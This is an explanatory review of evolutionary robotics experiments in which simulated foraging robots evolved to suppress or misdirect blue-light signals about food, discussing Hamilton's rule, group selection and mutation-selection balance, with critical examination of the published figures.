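# Deception and information suppression in evolved robots and artificial-life populations

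## Cues, signals and deception in artificial evolution

Artificial evolution is the breeding of computer programs, or of robots controlled by them, by copying the more successful ones with random errors over many generations. Engineers use it to find designs, and biologists use it to watch processes that are hard to observe in nature. One such process is the evolution of communication, which is hard to study because calls and flashes leave no fossils, and highly social animals reproduce slowly and are hard to breed in a laboratory. Since the early 1990s, researchers have let simulated robots and other artificial creatures compete for food or computing resources in settings where one individual could affect another through some channel. In several of these populations, individuals evolved to hide information that others were using or to give off misleading information.

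In this setting, "deception" describes how a behaviour affects those who respond to it and why the behaviour spread. It implies nothing about what a robot wants or knows.

### The evolutionary loop

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, reduce evolution to replication, variation and selection. None of these requires DNA, since a computer can copy a string of bits, alter a few of them at random, and use some rule to select which copies to copy again. Alan Turing suggested in the 1950s that intelligent machines might come about this way. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, date the first such experiments with autonomous robots to the early 1990s.

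Mitri (2009), in *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, a doctoral thesis from Lausanne, describes a loop that is typical of the field. It begins with 1,000 random genomes, each a string of 264 bits. The bits encode 33 numbers between −1 and 1, at eight bits per number, and these numbers are the connection weights of a small neural network, the robot's controller. The network has eleven inputs: one for food underfoot, one for poison, eight for the amounts of red and blue light in the four quarters of the camera's view, and one constant. It has three outputs, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, squashed into the range from −1 to 1:

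output = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁)

Two outputs drive the left and right tracks. If the third is above zero, the robot's blue lamp is on. The controller repeats this calculation every 50 milliseconds.

The robots then forage in groups of ten, for ten trials of one minute each. A robot gains a point for every 50-millisecond cycle that it spends at the food and loses one for every cycle at the poison. The total is its fitness, the score that decides whose genome goes into the next generation. (All this happens in a physics simulator. At the end Mitri loaded evolved genomes into real robots, which behaved in the same way.)

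After the trials, the program ranks all 1,000 robots, keeps the genomes of the best 200 and draws random pairs from them. With a probability of 0.2, it cuts both genomes of a pair at a random point and swaps the ends, a step analogous to sexual recombination. It keeps one genome from each pair and mutates each bit with a probability of 0.01, so a typical offspring carries two or three mutations. A thousand offspring make up the next generation. Mitri ran this process for 500 generations and repeated the whole experiment from new random genomes, for a total of 20 independent replicates.

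The scoring rule neither rewards nor penalizes a robot for lighting its lamp, so any change in how robots use their lamps has to come from how the light affects other robots' movements. Unplanned habits like this are common. Floreano and Keller describe an earlier robot that evolved to drive through a maze without collisions. It was round and could drive equally well in both directions, and the scoring rule favored neither, yet in every replicate the best robots drove with their better-equipped side in front. They also settled at about half their top speed, because their sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds and faster robots hit the walls.

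A fitness function is a scoring rule that the experimenter writes, and Lehman and colleagues liken it to a horse breeder's choice of which animals to pair. Evolution can also run in a computer without a score. Programs that copy themselves share limited memory and processor time, and those that copy themselves faster or hold on to their space longer leave more descendants. Tierra and Avida are two such systems, and the programs in them are called digital organisms. In these systems, a trick that diverts resources from a neighbour directly helps a program leave more offspring. With a fitness function, the trick helps only if it raises the score, which makes it easier to see why a behaviour spread but also means that the experimenter chose what counts as success.

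### Cues, signals and two ways to mislead

A cue is information that an individual gives off as a by-product of its behaviour. In Mitri's example, a small nocturnal rodent brushes against leaves as it crosses the forest floor, and a bird of prey hears it. The rustle is very informative to the bird, but rodents did not evolve to rustle for the benefit of birds. A signal is behaviour that selection has shaped because of its effect on those who perceive it. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* quotes a stricter definition used by evolutionary theorists, which adds that the receiver's response must have evolved too. This excludes a shove, which makes another animal move without depending on an evolved response.

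Whether a behaviour is a cue or a signal depends on its evolutionary history, so observing the behaviour alone is not enough to tell. The same blue flash could be a cue in generation 5 and a signal in generation 100. This makes the distinction hard to draw in birds, but in artificial evolution the experimenter can record and examine every generation.

When a cue helps rivals or predators, selection can favour individuals that give away less useful information. This is information suppression, and rodents would be an example if they evolved to tread softly or keep off noisy ground. False signalling is an evolved emission that leads receivers to respond as if something false were true. Great tits do this when they give alarm calls with no predator nearby, which scares other birds away from a crowded feeding place. Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014) make the same distinction in *Simulating the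 Real Origins of Communication*, for simulated agents that carry lights and look for food. An agent suppresses information if it leaves its light off while on food, and signals dishonestly if it switches its light on away from food.

A robot that turns its lamp off at the food and on everywhere else both withholds information and sends a misleading signal. Determining how much harm this does requires measuring its effect on the receivers as well as recording its lamp. Mitri proposes two baselines for measuring that effect. A signal is unreliable if it leaves receivers worse off than a random signal would, and deceptive if it leaves them worse off than no signal.

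A hypothetical example shows the difference between an unreliable signal and a deceptive one. Suppose that robots blind to blue light collect 10 units of food on average, and that robots which can see blue lamps flickering at random collect 14, because lamps cluster where robots have stopped to feed. If the use of the lamp then evolves and the receivers' intake drops to 12, the signal is unreliable, since they did better with random flickering, but they still collect more than blind robots. If their intake drops to 8, the signal is deceptive, since they would do better blind.

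The thesis's glossary also requires a deceptive signal to have evolved because it harms receivers, so light that misleads by accident does not count. This matters for the thesis's own robots, which looked deceptive at first but which Mitri eventually described as concealing information.

Natural cases are not always easy to classify. Mitri classes ravens' leading rivals to empty food stores as deceptive, and bluffing, camouflage and mimicry as merely unreliable. That seems doubtful for mimicry, because an insect that wastes time on a mimic seems worse off than one that never noticed it.

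Both definitions depend on how receivers perform under different conditions and on what selection acted on. Neither refers to intentions or beliefs, which these robots could hardly hold. The controller is the single weighted sum given above. Its only memory is a trace of the last contact with food or poison, which fades by 5% every 50 milliseconds. It represents other robots only as the amount of blue in each quarter of the image, and it does not represent what they believe. A lamp goes dark at the food because the weight from the food sensor to the lamp is negative enough, and because robots with such weights left more copies.

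### Why information about food is expensive

Robots in Mitri's experiments lost no energy or points for using their lamps. But a robot that attracted others by emitting light near the food risked losing its place, because only eight of the ten robots in a group could fit around the food at once and they sometimes pushed each other off it.

According to the handicap principle, a well-known account in biology, a signal stays honest if producing it reduces a weak signaller's fitness more than a strong one's. The principle does not explain honest signalling with a lamp that every robot can light without losing fitness. In that case, whether honesty benefits a robot can depend on which other robots are in its group and which robots get to reproduce.

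Relatedness (r) measures how genetically similar the members of a group are compared with the population at large. It is 1 in a group of clones and 0 in a group assembled at random. In these experiments, it equals the chance that two randomly chosen members of a group are clones of each other. In a group of seven clones and one outsider, each clone has six clones among its seven groupmates and the outsider has none, so r = 7/8 × 6/7 = 0.75.

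In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a behaviour that is costly to the individual and helpful to others will spread. Hamilton's rule is

rb > c

where c is the cost to the one who acts and b the total benefit to those who receive. Suppose a robot lights up at the food. It loses 1 unit through crowding, and each of its nine groupmates gains 0.5. Then c = 1 and b = 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. Among strangers r = 0, so rb = 0, which is less than 1, and lighting up dies out. Among clones r = 1, so rb = 4.5, and lighting up spreads. The break-even point is r = 1/4.5, or about 0.22.

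*Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* explains that, for a gene, it makes no difference whose body holds its copies, as long as they outnumber those of the rival version. In a group of ten clones, either all light up or none do. If all do, each robot loses 1 and gains 0.5 from each of the nine others, for a net gain of 3.5. If none do, they gain nothing. If one dark robot is instead placed among nine unrelated robots that light up, it gains 4.5 and loses nothing, while each of the nine gains 4 from the other eight and loses 1, for a net gain of 3. If the experimenter ranks individuals, the dark robot always scores higher than its groupmates and its descendants take over, even though a group made up entirely of such robots gains nothing.

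Selecting whole groups removes the advantage of staying dark while others light up. In Mitri's group-selection treatment, every robot in the best 20 of the 100 groups entered the breeding pool, whatever its own score. Each robot that lights up adds 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 to its group's total. A robot that stays dark while others light up outscores its groupmates but has no more offspring than they do. Providing information that lowers a robot's own score can therefore persist under group selection, even when the robots in a group are unrelated.

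Hamilton's original derivation assumes that selection is weak and that costs and benefits simply add up, so it was not obvious that his rule would hold in robots where one mutation can have large effects. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested it on simulated robots that could either keep a food item or share its value among seven groupmates. They ran 20 populations for each of the 25 combinations of five levels of relatedness (r) and five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b). Sharing evolved whenever r was greater than c/b, and drifted around its starting level of one half when the two were equal. The rule held even though over 40% of the single mutations they tried changed a robot's performance by more than a quarter.

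The test is impressive, but Waibel and colleagues set the costs and benefits by hand so that they added up exactly. In a foraging group, the cost c depends on how many robots are already at the food. The third robot to arrive has little effect on the first, but the ninth may displace it. Hamilton's rule therefore predicts the direction of relatedness's effect, but it would be wrong to expect a sharp threshold at 0.22 in a real arena.

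Other experiments had similar results. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, simulated robots paired with clones evolved to help their partners in a foraging task, while robots paired with strangers helped less often than chance, which means they actively avoided helping. Popat, Pollitt and colleagues (2015), in *Conflict of interest and signal interference*, bred bacteria that communicate by signals and found that honest signalling broke down, in relative terms, as relatedness fell.

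### How a signal can get started

Honest and deceptive signalling both require an existing signal, and how signals first evolve is a separate puzzle. Signalling and responding each seem to need the other to evolve first, because an individual gains nothing by signalling when nobody responds or by being able to respond to a signal that nobody sends.

Blythe and Scott-Phillips simulated the emergence of communication among agents living on a grid with scattered food. Four inherited numbers governed how much an agent moved, whether it moved towards lights, how much it used its own light, and whether it did so on food. Communication would have helped every agent, but it never emerged in 500 runs of 1,000 generations that started with all four numbers at zero. It could emerge when the agents started out either lighting up on food or moving towards lights.

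The first of these routes worked better. Moving around finds some food even when nobody signals, whereas switching on a light brings no benefit by itself. When Blythe and Scott-Phillips compensated for this, the difference between the routes disappeared. They made lights visible only to agents with identical inherited numbers, to remove any reason to cheat, so the result helps explain how signals begin but leaves open whether they stay honest.

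A cue is an action that already exists and happens to be informative, and there is good evidence that populations evolve to use cues even when a purpose-built signal is available. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023) placed a sender and a receiver on a ring with a nest and five feeding sites, one of which held food. Only the sender could detect the food, and the pair's score depended on the receiver finding it. The sender had a signal of adjustable strength, which the researchers expected to evolve to encode the food's location. After 25,000 generations, signal strength did not consistently carry any useful information. Receivers relied instead on timing. A sender returned to the nest sooner from a near site than from a far one, so the time when its signal first reached the receiver indicated where the food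 was. Within a few generations of the sender's timing first varying with the food's location, performance in all 40 populations rose above the maximum for pairs that did not communicate.

When Bernard and colleagues fixed the sender's movements so that timing gave the receiver no information, the populations did evolve to use signal strength. Their final score was slightly higher than that of populations free to use timing (0.510 against 0.472). But the populations free to use timing evolved communication 42 times faster, and they relied on timing because it was available first.

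Sender and receiver shared a score in that experiment, so neither could benefit from misleading the other. Mitri gives an example of what can happen when interests conflict. Injured birds move awkwardly, and predators evolve to attack birds that move this way. A healthy parent can then feign a broken wing to draw a predator away from its young, which works only because awkward movement was once a true cue of injury. Mitri's robots had a cue of this kind almost from the start, since random genomes switch the lamps on about half the time and the light is brightest wherever robots gather.

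## Robots that lit up away from the food

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) first described the robots in Mitri's thesis in a shorter article, *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*. They bred the robots under four combinations of relatedness and level of selection. In three, the robots evolved to use their lamps in ways that helped their groups find food. In the fourth, where unrelated robots competed as individuals, the robots lit their lamps away from the food, yet most populations still drove towards blue light.

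### The arena and the robots

The arena measured 3 by 3 metres and held a food source and a poison source, each 1 metre from one of two opposite corners. Both glowed red, and robots could see the glow from anywhere in the arena. The sources differed only in the colour of the paper disc beneath them, which was grey under the food and black under the poison. Each disc had a radius of 25 cm, and a robot's ground sensors could detect its colour only once the robot had driven onto it.

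At the start of a trial, a robot's camera picks up two red lights, one at the food and one at the poison, which look the same. Blue light from other robots can show which is which. Blue light at the food marks it directly, and because there are only two red lights, blue light at the poison identifies the other one as the food. The controller is only a single layer of weighted sums, but it can use either signal. If its weights steer the robot towards both red and blue, the robot heads for the red light with blue around it. If they steer it towards red and away from blue, it heads for the other red light.

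Only eight of the ten robots could feed at once because of the sizes of the robots and the food source. Eight robots, each 12 cm across, fit in a ring around the 20 cm wide food source, but a ninth does not. A robot in a second row would have its centre about 25.1 cm from the middle of the source, just beyond the edge of the paper.

The article describes the same controller as Mitri's thesis, but without the constant input. That leaves ten inputs and three outputs, so the genome encodes 30 eight-bit weights and is 240 bits long instead of 264. The article also gives a lower recombination rate (0.05 instead of 0.2). Both accounts report the same counts, and the same correlations to the second decimal, so presumably they describe the same runs and one of them is slightly wrong. The differences probably don't affect any of the results.

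As in the thesis, a robot gained a point for each cycle it spent at the food and lost a point for each cycle at the poison. Each trial lasted one minute, or 1,200 cycles, and began with the robots in random positions.

### Four treatments and their controls

Each population in Floreano and colleagues' experiment had 100 colonies of ten robots. To make colonies of clones (r = 1), the program bred 100 new genomes from the selected robots and gave each genome to all ten robots in a colony. To make colonies of unrelated robots (r = 0), it bred 1,000 new genomes and assigned them to robots at random. The parents were either the 200 best robots (individual selection) or all the robots in the 20 best colonies (colony selection). Combining the two choices gave four treatments, each run for 500 generations in 20 replicates.

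Each treatment also had a control of 20 more populations that evolved in the same way but with the blue lamps disabled. Without communication, the robots in all four treatments still evolved to find the food quickly and stay there, and more than half reached it within 30 seconds.

Among the controls, clones under colony selection scored highest and unrelated robots under colony selection scored lowest. The two treatments with individual selection fell in between and did not differ significantly from each other. Communication cannot explain these gaps, since none of these robots could light up. Floreano and colleagues attribute them to differences in how efficiently selection works. When the program selects whole colonies of unrelated robots, for example, it copies poor foragers in good colonies and discards good foragers in poor ones. The fair comparison is therefore between each treatment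 and its own control, because comparing treatments with each other would mix the effect of the lamps with the effect of the breeding scheme.

In that comparison, working lamps significantly raised the average score in three treatments, by 7.1% to 16.7% according to figures in Mitri's thesis. For unrelated robots under individual selection, working lamps significantly lowered the score, by 4.7%.

### Two conventions that helped

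Floreano and colleagues summarized the behaviour of each population with two numbers. The first compares how often robots have their lamps on at the two sources:

s = (share of time at the food with the lamp on) − (share of time at the poison with the lamp on)

A colony that lights up 80% of the time at the food and 10% of the time at the poison has s = 0.7. A colony that always lights up at the poison and never at the food has s = −1.

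The second number, b, measures the response to blue light. The researchers placed a robot 50 cm from a stationary robot whose lamp was on, let the first robot move for ten cycles (half a second), and recorded whether it had come closer or moved away. They did this four times with each robot and subtracted the share of retreats from the share of approaches. If the ten robots of a colony approach in 26 of their 40 tests and retreat in the other 14, b = (26 − 14)/40 = 0.3.

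Among clones under colony selection, 12 of the 20 replicates evolved to light up mainly at the food, and the other eight mainly at the poison. The robots' responses to blue light mostly matched, with robots approaching it in all 12 food-marking populations and avoiding it in seven of the eight poison-marking ones. Across the 20 replicates, the rank correlation between s and b was 0.74.

Populations that marked the food scored 259.6 on average, about a third more than the 197.0 of those that marked the poison. Floreano and colleagues suggest this is because a robot can keep its lamp on for as long as it feeds, and because its blue light remains visible when the bodies of feeding robots block the red light of the food. The scoring rule also disadvantages robots that mark the poison, because they lose a point for every cycle they stay there.

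(The units of these scores are puzzling. Mitri gives the same two results as 0.43 and 0.33, meaning the share of a trial that the average robot spent at the food minus the share it spent at the poison. Dividing 259.6 by 0.43 gives about 600 cycles per trial, half the number that both accounts state. The ratio between the conventions is the same either way.)

### The valley between the conventions

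No population of clones under colony selection changed its convention during the last 200 generations, although the poison-marking populations could have scored a third higher by switching. If a mutation makes the robots in a poison-marking colony light up at the food instead, they still steer away from blue light, so each robot that starts to feed drives the others off. If a mutation makes them steer towards blue light while they still light up at the poison, they end up at the poison. In both cases the colony scores worse than its unmutated neighbours and leaves no descendants.

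A colony could avoid the loss by changing both when it lights its lamps and how it responds to blue light in the same generation, but different weights control the two behaviors. The food and poison sensors each have one connection to the lamp, while the response to blue light depends on eight connections, from the four blue inputs to the two tracks. Mutation changes an average of only 2.4 of the genome's 240 bits, so matching changes in both behaviors are very unlikely.

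Floreano and colleagues therefore describe each convention as a peak, with a valley of lower scores in between. They compare the outcome to the dialects of the honeybee's dance, where an arbitrary or imperfect system can persist because any change towards a better one would first disrupt communication. The argument is convincing, but they inferred the valley from the absence of switches and did not build and score the intermediate robots. The eighth poison-marking replicate also fits the argument poorly. Its robots did not on the whole avoid blue light, so a partial mismatch between signal and response can evidently persist.

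The same two conventions evolved in two other treatments, clones under individual selection and unrelated robots under colony selection. This is the direction Hamilton's rule and group selection theory predict. Marking the food again brought higher scores than marking the poison, and lamp use again correlated with a matching response (0.81 and 0.60).

In these treatments, however, four poison-marking populations switched to marking the food in the last 200 generations. Three consisted of clones under individual selection and one of unrelated robots under colony selection. The poison-marking populations in these treatments marked the poison only weakly. When they detected poison, clones under individual selection had their lamps on 18.3% of the time and unrelated robots under colony selection 24.0% of the time, compared with 82.3% for clones under colony selection. If a lamp at the poison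 is usually off, robots gain little from avoiding blue light, and a mutation that disrupts the arrangement does little harm. The fitness valley between the two conventions is then shallow enough to cross. Four switches are not many, but all were to the better convention, and none happened where the marking was strong.

### From the simulator to physical robots

The robots evolved entirely in a physics simulator, as using physical robots would have been impractical. Each population went through 500,000 one-minute trials (100 colonies × 10 trials × 500 generations), which would take ten physical robots 347 days of continuous running. The experiment had 160 populations, including the controls.

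After evolution ended, Floreano and colleagues loaded an evolved genome into physical robots and reported that they behaved like the simulated ones. Their evidence is a film and a photograph of robots glowing blue around the food. The transfer shows that an evolved controller can work with real cameras, tracks and lamps, and does not depend on a quirk of the simulator.

The article gives no scores for the physical robots and no number of trials, so "the same behaviour" is a judgement by eye. The photograph shows robots marking the food, and nothing indicates that the researchers also transferred robots from the treatment in which lamps lowered the score, so the evidence that robots used lamps misleadingly comes from simulation. No evolution took place in hardware, where worn motors or uneven lamps might have changed what selection favoured.

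Mitri gives a different reason for modelling real machines. A crowd at the food made blue light informative because of the size of the robots' bodies and the way their cameras work, not because anyone designed the arena to have this effect. The simulator included these features only because it copied existing robots. A more abstract model might have left them out, and then there would have been no cue.

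### Unrelated robots under individual selection

Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues (2020), in *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, describe the 2007 experiment as prominent but report only the two helpful conventions. They conclude from this and similar work that communication evolves to give populations an advantage over those that evolved without the means to communicate, but the fourth treatment is a counterexample.

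In this treatment, the colonies consisted of unrelated robots that competed individually for a place in the breeding pool. In all 20 replicates, robots tended to light up when they were far from the food. In 17 of the 20, robots also tended to approach blue light, even though avoiding or ignoring it would seem more useful. If approach and avoidance were equally likely, the expected number of replicates showing approach would be 10, with a standard deviation of √(20 × ½ × ½) ≈ 2.24. Seventeen is 3.13 standard deviations above that, so chance is a poor explanation for the result.

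The result is odd because, in an arena with two red lights, a lamp that is reliably dark at the food and lit at the poison is as informative as one that is lit at the food. Robots would only have to steer away from blue light for the misleading lamps to become the poison-marking convention. These populations instead combined lamps lit away from the food with an attraction to blue light, a mismatch that would ruin a colony of clones.

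This mismatch can persist among unrelated robots because the signaller and the receiver have different genomes. In a colony of clones, when one robot lights up in the wrong place and another follows it, the loss falls on their shared genome. Among unrelated robots, the follower's loss does not harm the signaller and may free a place at the food. The follower also cannot learn from the experience because, as Cambier and colleagues point out, evolved signals of this kind trigger hard-wired reactions. A robot that follows a misleading lamp in one trial will do the same in the next, and only selection over generations can change its response.

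Floreano and colleagues call this a deceptive signalling strategy. The lower score fits that description, since by Mitri's later definition a deceptive signal leaves receivers worse off than no signal would. But the control populations had evolved without lamps for 500 generations, so the 4.7% difference is between populations with separate histories. A more direct test would have been to cut the blue inputs to the evolved robots' controllers and see whether they found more food. The figure is also an average over all robots, so it does not show whether the ones that approached blue light were the ones that did worse.

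The measure of lamp use, s, also cannot distinguish false signalling from information suppression. Robots in a population with s = −0.5 might light up half the time at the poison and never at the food, or all the time at the poison and half the time at the food. Random controllers light up about half the time everywhere. Compared with them, the robots in the first case have only gone dark at the food, which is suppression, while those in the second case light up more at the poison, which is false signalling. Floreano and colleagues do not give separate frequencies for the food, the poison and the rest of the arena in this treatment, so it is unclear how much of each there was.

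The incentives also favour suppression over lighting up away from the food. A robot that turns its lamp off at the food benefits directly if fewer rivals arrive. When a robot lights up elsewhere, any place it keeps free at the food goes to whichever robots are feeding at the time. If it keeps its lamp on while it drives to the food, it may even lead others there.

Mitri seems to have reconsidered calling this behaviour deceptive. The second chapter of her thesis repeats most of the 2007 article word for word but drops the label. The label has still had some influence. *After 150 years of watching*, an article on the study of animal behaviour, cites the experiment as a sign that functionally deceptive behaviour may emerge at low levels of complexity. It concludes that species should be compared by how complex or how independent of context their deception is, not by whether they deceive at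 all. That conclusion may well be right, but the 2007 data support it only weakly if the robots were mostly hiding information.

### Why the robots still approached blue light

According to Floreano and colleagues, the attraction to blue light evolved first, when blue light was still a cue to the food's location. The first controllers were random, so about half of the robots would have their lamps on in any given situation. Once robots could find the food and stay there, most of the lit lamps were near the food. If six of ten robots are feeding and half of all lamps are on, about three lamps shine from one spot while the other two are scattered around the arena. Robots that steered towards blue light therefore reached the food sooner. Lighting up far from the food evolved later. It reduced competition at the food because the other robots already approached blue light.

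This account requires the attraction to blue light to have evolved before lamps went dark at the food. Otherwise, steering towards blue light would have brought no benefit and would not have spread. Red and blue light reach the controller through separate inputs with separate weights, so the attraction to blue is unlikely to have been a by-product of evolving to approach the red glow of the food, though that would be a simpler explanation.

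One of the two pieces of evidence Floreano and colleagues offer is a further experiment in which robots had to light their lamps at random throughout and could not evolve to do otherwise. These robots evolved to approach blue light, as the account requires. This directly tests the first step and is the best evidence in the article, but the article gives it only one sentence, with no numbers and the note "data not shown".

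Mitri, Floreano and Keller returned to the same robots in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (2009), and the chapter of Mitri's thesis based on that work describes the random-light experiment in full. Each lamp came on with probability one half in every time step. Blue light was significantly brighter near the food than elsewhere in every generation after the second, and the robots' tendency to approach it was significant after generation 9. These results support the first step of the explanation, but readers in 2007 did not have them.

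The article does give a statistical test for the other piece of evidence. In the populations whose use of the lamp could evolve, the attraction to blue light weakened significantly over the last 200 generations (p < 0.05). This is consistent with the attraction being left over from a time when blue light was a better guide to the food. But the support is weak, because an attraction that had evolved for some other reason could also fade once it stopped being useful. The decline also doesn't show whether the attraction came before the misleading use of the lamps.

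Settling the order of events requires knowing how robots used their lamps and responded to blue light in every generation. The 2007 article describes both only at the end of the runs, but Mitri's thesis has the full record. It shows a marked decline in attraction to blue light much earlier, between generations 36 and 200.

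## Robots that stopped marking the food

Mitri and colleagues (2009) followed unrelated robots that competed as individuals through all 500 generations. In the earlier work, this was the only treatment in which working lamps lowered the score. The 2009 study used the same arena, controller and scoring rule. The robots' use of their lamps could evolve in 20 replicates. In 20 control replicates, the lamps came on at random, so feeding robots gave off light but selection could not change when they did.

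The robots whose lamp use could evolve soon lit up much less at the food, but they never quite stopped. Much of the article is an attempt to explain why.

### Random light as a cue

In the control, the robots emitted light at random, but the light still became a cue to the food because robots that found the food stayed there.

The paper discs under the food and the poison each cover about 2.4% of the arena, so a few lit robots at the food make it much brighter than the rest of the floor. If six of the ten robots are feeding and half of all lamps are on, three lamps light 2.4% of the floor and two light the remaining 97.6%, which makes the food about 60 times as bright per unit of area as everywhere else.

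The robots' attraction to blue light became significant after generation 9. From then on, their average response was 0.2 on the scale from −1 to 1, which means there were 20 more approaches than retreats per 100 tests.

### The information index

To measure how much the blue light revealed about the food's location, Mitri and colleagues ranked the four quarters of each robot's camera image from the most blue light to the least. They did this at every time step until the robot reached the food, noting which quarter contained the food. Over many time steps this gives four proportions, where p₁ is how often the food lay in the quarter with the most blue light and p₄ is how often it lay in the quarter with the least.

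If blue light has nothing to do with the food, all four proportions are 0.25. If the food always lies in the brightest quarter, p₁ is 1 and the others are 0. Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, places any set of proportions between these extremes:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

H is 0 when the direction of the food is certain. It is highest when all four proportions are equal, where it reaches ln 4, or about 1.39. The information index I is the share of this maximum uncertainty that the light removes:

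I = (Hmax − H) / Hmax

Suppose the food lies in the brightest quarter 48% of the time, in the second brightest 27%, in the third 15% and in the darkest 10%. The four terms of H are 0.352, 0.354, 0.285 and 0.230, which add up to 1.22, so I = (1.39 − 1.22)/1.39, or about 0.12. A robot that always headed for the brightest quarter would choose correctly 48% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. The highest value of I in the experiment with evolving lamps was also 0.12, though other proportions could produce the same value.

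The index depends on how well the light predicts the food's direction, and it stays the same if the order of the quarters, from brightest to darkest, is reversed. If the food lay in the darkest quarter 48% of the time and in the brightest 10%, the index would still be 0.12, so light that reliably pointed away from the food would count as informative. The index also includes time steps in which a robot sees no blue light, as Mitri explains in her thesis, so it can fall when robots use their lamps less everywhere, even if the remaining light is as good a guide as before.

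### From random light to dim light

When lamp use could evolve, the robots still lit up at random for the first three generations, and their lighting frequency did not differ significantly from 0.5 in any part of the arena. The robots then became better at finding the food, and the information index rose to its peak of 0.12 at generation 16.

It fell steeply from there until generation 46, and after generation 22 it was always significantly lower than in the control with random light. The robots had begun to light up less, and the decrease was greatest at the food. In every generation after the 52nd, they were significantly less likely to have their lamps on at the food than at the poison. In all but one of those generations, they were also significantly less likely to have them on at the food than in the rest of the arena.

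Most of the fall in information thus came before the difference between the food and other places was reliably significant. This may be because the general dimming lowers the index by itself. It may also be because, with only 20 replicates, a real difference can take a while to become significant in every generation.

The robots' attraction to blue light kept rising until generation 36, 20 generations after the information in the light had peaked. It then declined until about generation 200, while in the control it continued to rise. This delay makes sense if selection on the response depends on how informative the light is at the time, regardless of whether that is increasing or decreasing. At generation 25 blue light was a worse guide than at generation 16, but steering towards it was presumably still better than ignoring it.

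From generation 36 to the end, the average response was 0.06, less than a third of the control's 0.2. It was still significantly above zero in every generation.

### Why suppression stopped short of zero

Some animals cannot avoid giving off cues, such as the sound a rodent makes as it moves across the forest floor. The robots, however, could keep their lamps off at the food with a few suitable weights, and by the end of the experiment most never lit up there. Something other than an inability to turn the lamp off must have kept the lamps on in the rest.

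Mitri and colleagues argue that suppressing the signal weakens the selection for suppressing it. A robot that lights up at the food loses points only if other robots come. Early in the experiment, blue light is a good guide to the food and robots are strongly attracted to it, so a robot that lights up while feeding attracts others and may lose its place. Robots that stay dark score higher and leave more copies of their genomes.

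As more robots feed without lighting up, blue light becomes a less reliable guide to the food. Robots gain less by steering towards it, so the attraction weakens. A robot that still lights up at the food then draws fewer rivals and loses fewer points than it would have 50 generations earlier, so selection removes its genome more slowly.

Meanwhile, mutation keeps turning some dark feeders into ones that light up in every generation. The population settles where mutation produces lit feeders as fast as selection removes them, a state called mutation-selection balance. If more robots light up than this, the light becomes more informative, attraction to it recovers, and selection against lighting up strengthens again. Mitri and colleagues estimate that the information reached its stable level after about 50 to 100 generations.

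A simplified calculation shows how much the weakening matters. Suppose mutation turns 1% of the dark feeders' offspring into lit feeders each generation, and lit feeders always leave 10% fewer offspring than dark ones. The share of lit feeders then settles near 0.01/0.1, or 10%. If mutation becomes a hundred times rarer, the share settles near 0.1%.

Now suppose instead that the disadvantage equals q, the share of lit feeders, so that it is 10% when a tenth of the robots light up and 1% when a hundredth do. Selection then removes about q² of the population in each generation, and q settles where q² equals the mutation rate. At a mutation rate of 1%, q is again 10%. If mutation becomes a hundred times rarer, q falls only tenfold, to 1%. Selection removes the last few lit feeders slowly because their disadvantage is so small.

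Mitri and colleagues estimated the strength of selection in each generation from the rank correlation between how often a robot lit up at the food and how well it scored. If the robots that lit up most scored worst, selection against lighting up was strong. Selection tended to be stronger when the robots' average attraction to blue light was higher, as the explanation predicts.

The relationship was weak, however. The correlation averaged 0.13, with an equally large standard deviation, and was significant in only 11 of the 20 replicates. Random starting positions make each generation's estimate noisy, which would hide part of a real relationship. But this relationship is central to the argument, and the evidence for it is only correlational. A stronger test would have held the robots' attraction at its early, high level and checked whether the lamps at the food then went completely dark.

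### A hundredfold fewer mutations

Mitri and colleagues tested the role of mutation by making mutation and recombination 100 times rarer from generation 250 to 500. They could not do this from the start because the populations would have had too little variation to evolve good foraging.

The article says the mutation rate changed from 0.1 to 0.001 per locus, while the thesis says it changed from 0.01 to 0.0001, probably because the article counts whole eight-bit genes and the thesis counts single bits. At 0.0001 per bit, about one new genome in 38 carries any mutation.

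With so few mutations, robots lit up at the food 8% of the time instead of 12%, but the information index and the attraction to blue light did not change significantly. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to better foraging. Fewer mutations also meant fewer robots with damaged steering, so more robots gathered at the food, and the larger group gave away about as much information as before even though each robot lit up less often.

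The article's figures make this plausible. The concentration of robots near the food was 0.83 with normal mutations and 0.91 with rare ones. The article doesn't define this measure, but it defines the concentration of light as the density at the food divided by the sum of the densities at the food, at the poison and elsewhere. If the same definition applies to the robots, their density at the food rose from about five times the other two densities combined to about ten times when mutations were rare. That would more than offset the loss of a third of the light.

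Lighting up at the food fell by only a third, which is more puzzling. Even in the simplified calculation with weakening selection, a hundredfold drop in mutation reduces it tenfold. The average may be misleading. The standard deviation across replicates, which the article gives after each average, rose from 0.1 to 0.24. With an average of only 0.08, a spread that wide requires a few replicates with very high values. For example, robots might never have lit up at the food in 18 replicates and lit up there 80% of the time in the other two.

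If the published figures are right, most populations almost completely suppressed their light once mutations were rare, while a few kept their lamps on. This would be stronger evidence for the role of mutation than the average suggests. It would also make it harder to explain why information and attraction did not change, since a larger group of robots emits no more light if all their lamps are off.

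### Differences between robots

At normal mutation rates, the robots still varied widely in how often they lit up at the food. Mitri and colleagues examined all 200,000 robots from the last ten generations of the 20 replicates and found that 61.5% never did so, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. The average was 13%, but few robots were close to it.

Responses to blue light varied too. The robots were slightly attracted to it on average, with a score of 0.05, but 32.6% had a negative score, meaning they retreated more often than they approached, and 36.1% scored more than twice the average.

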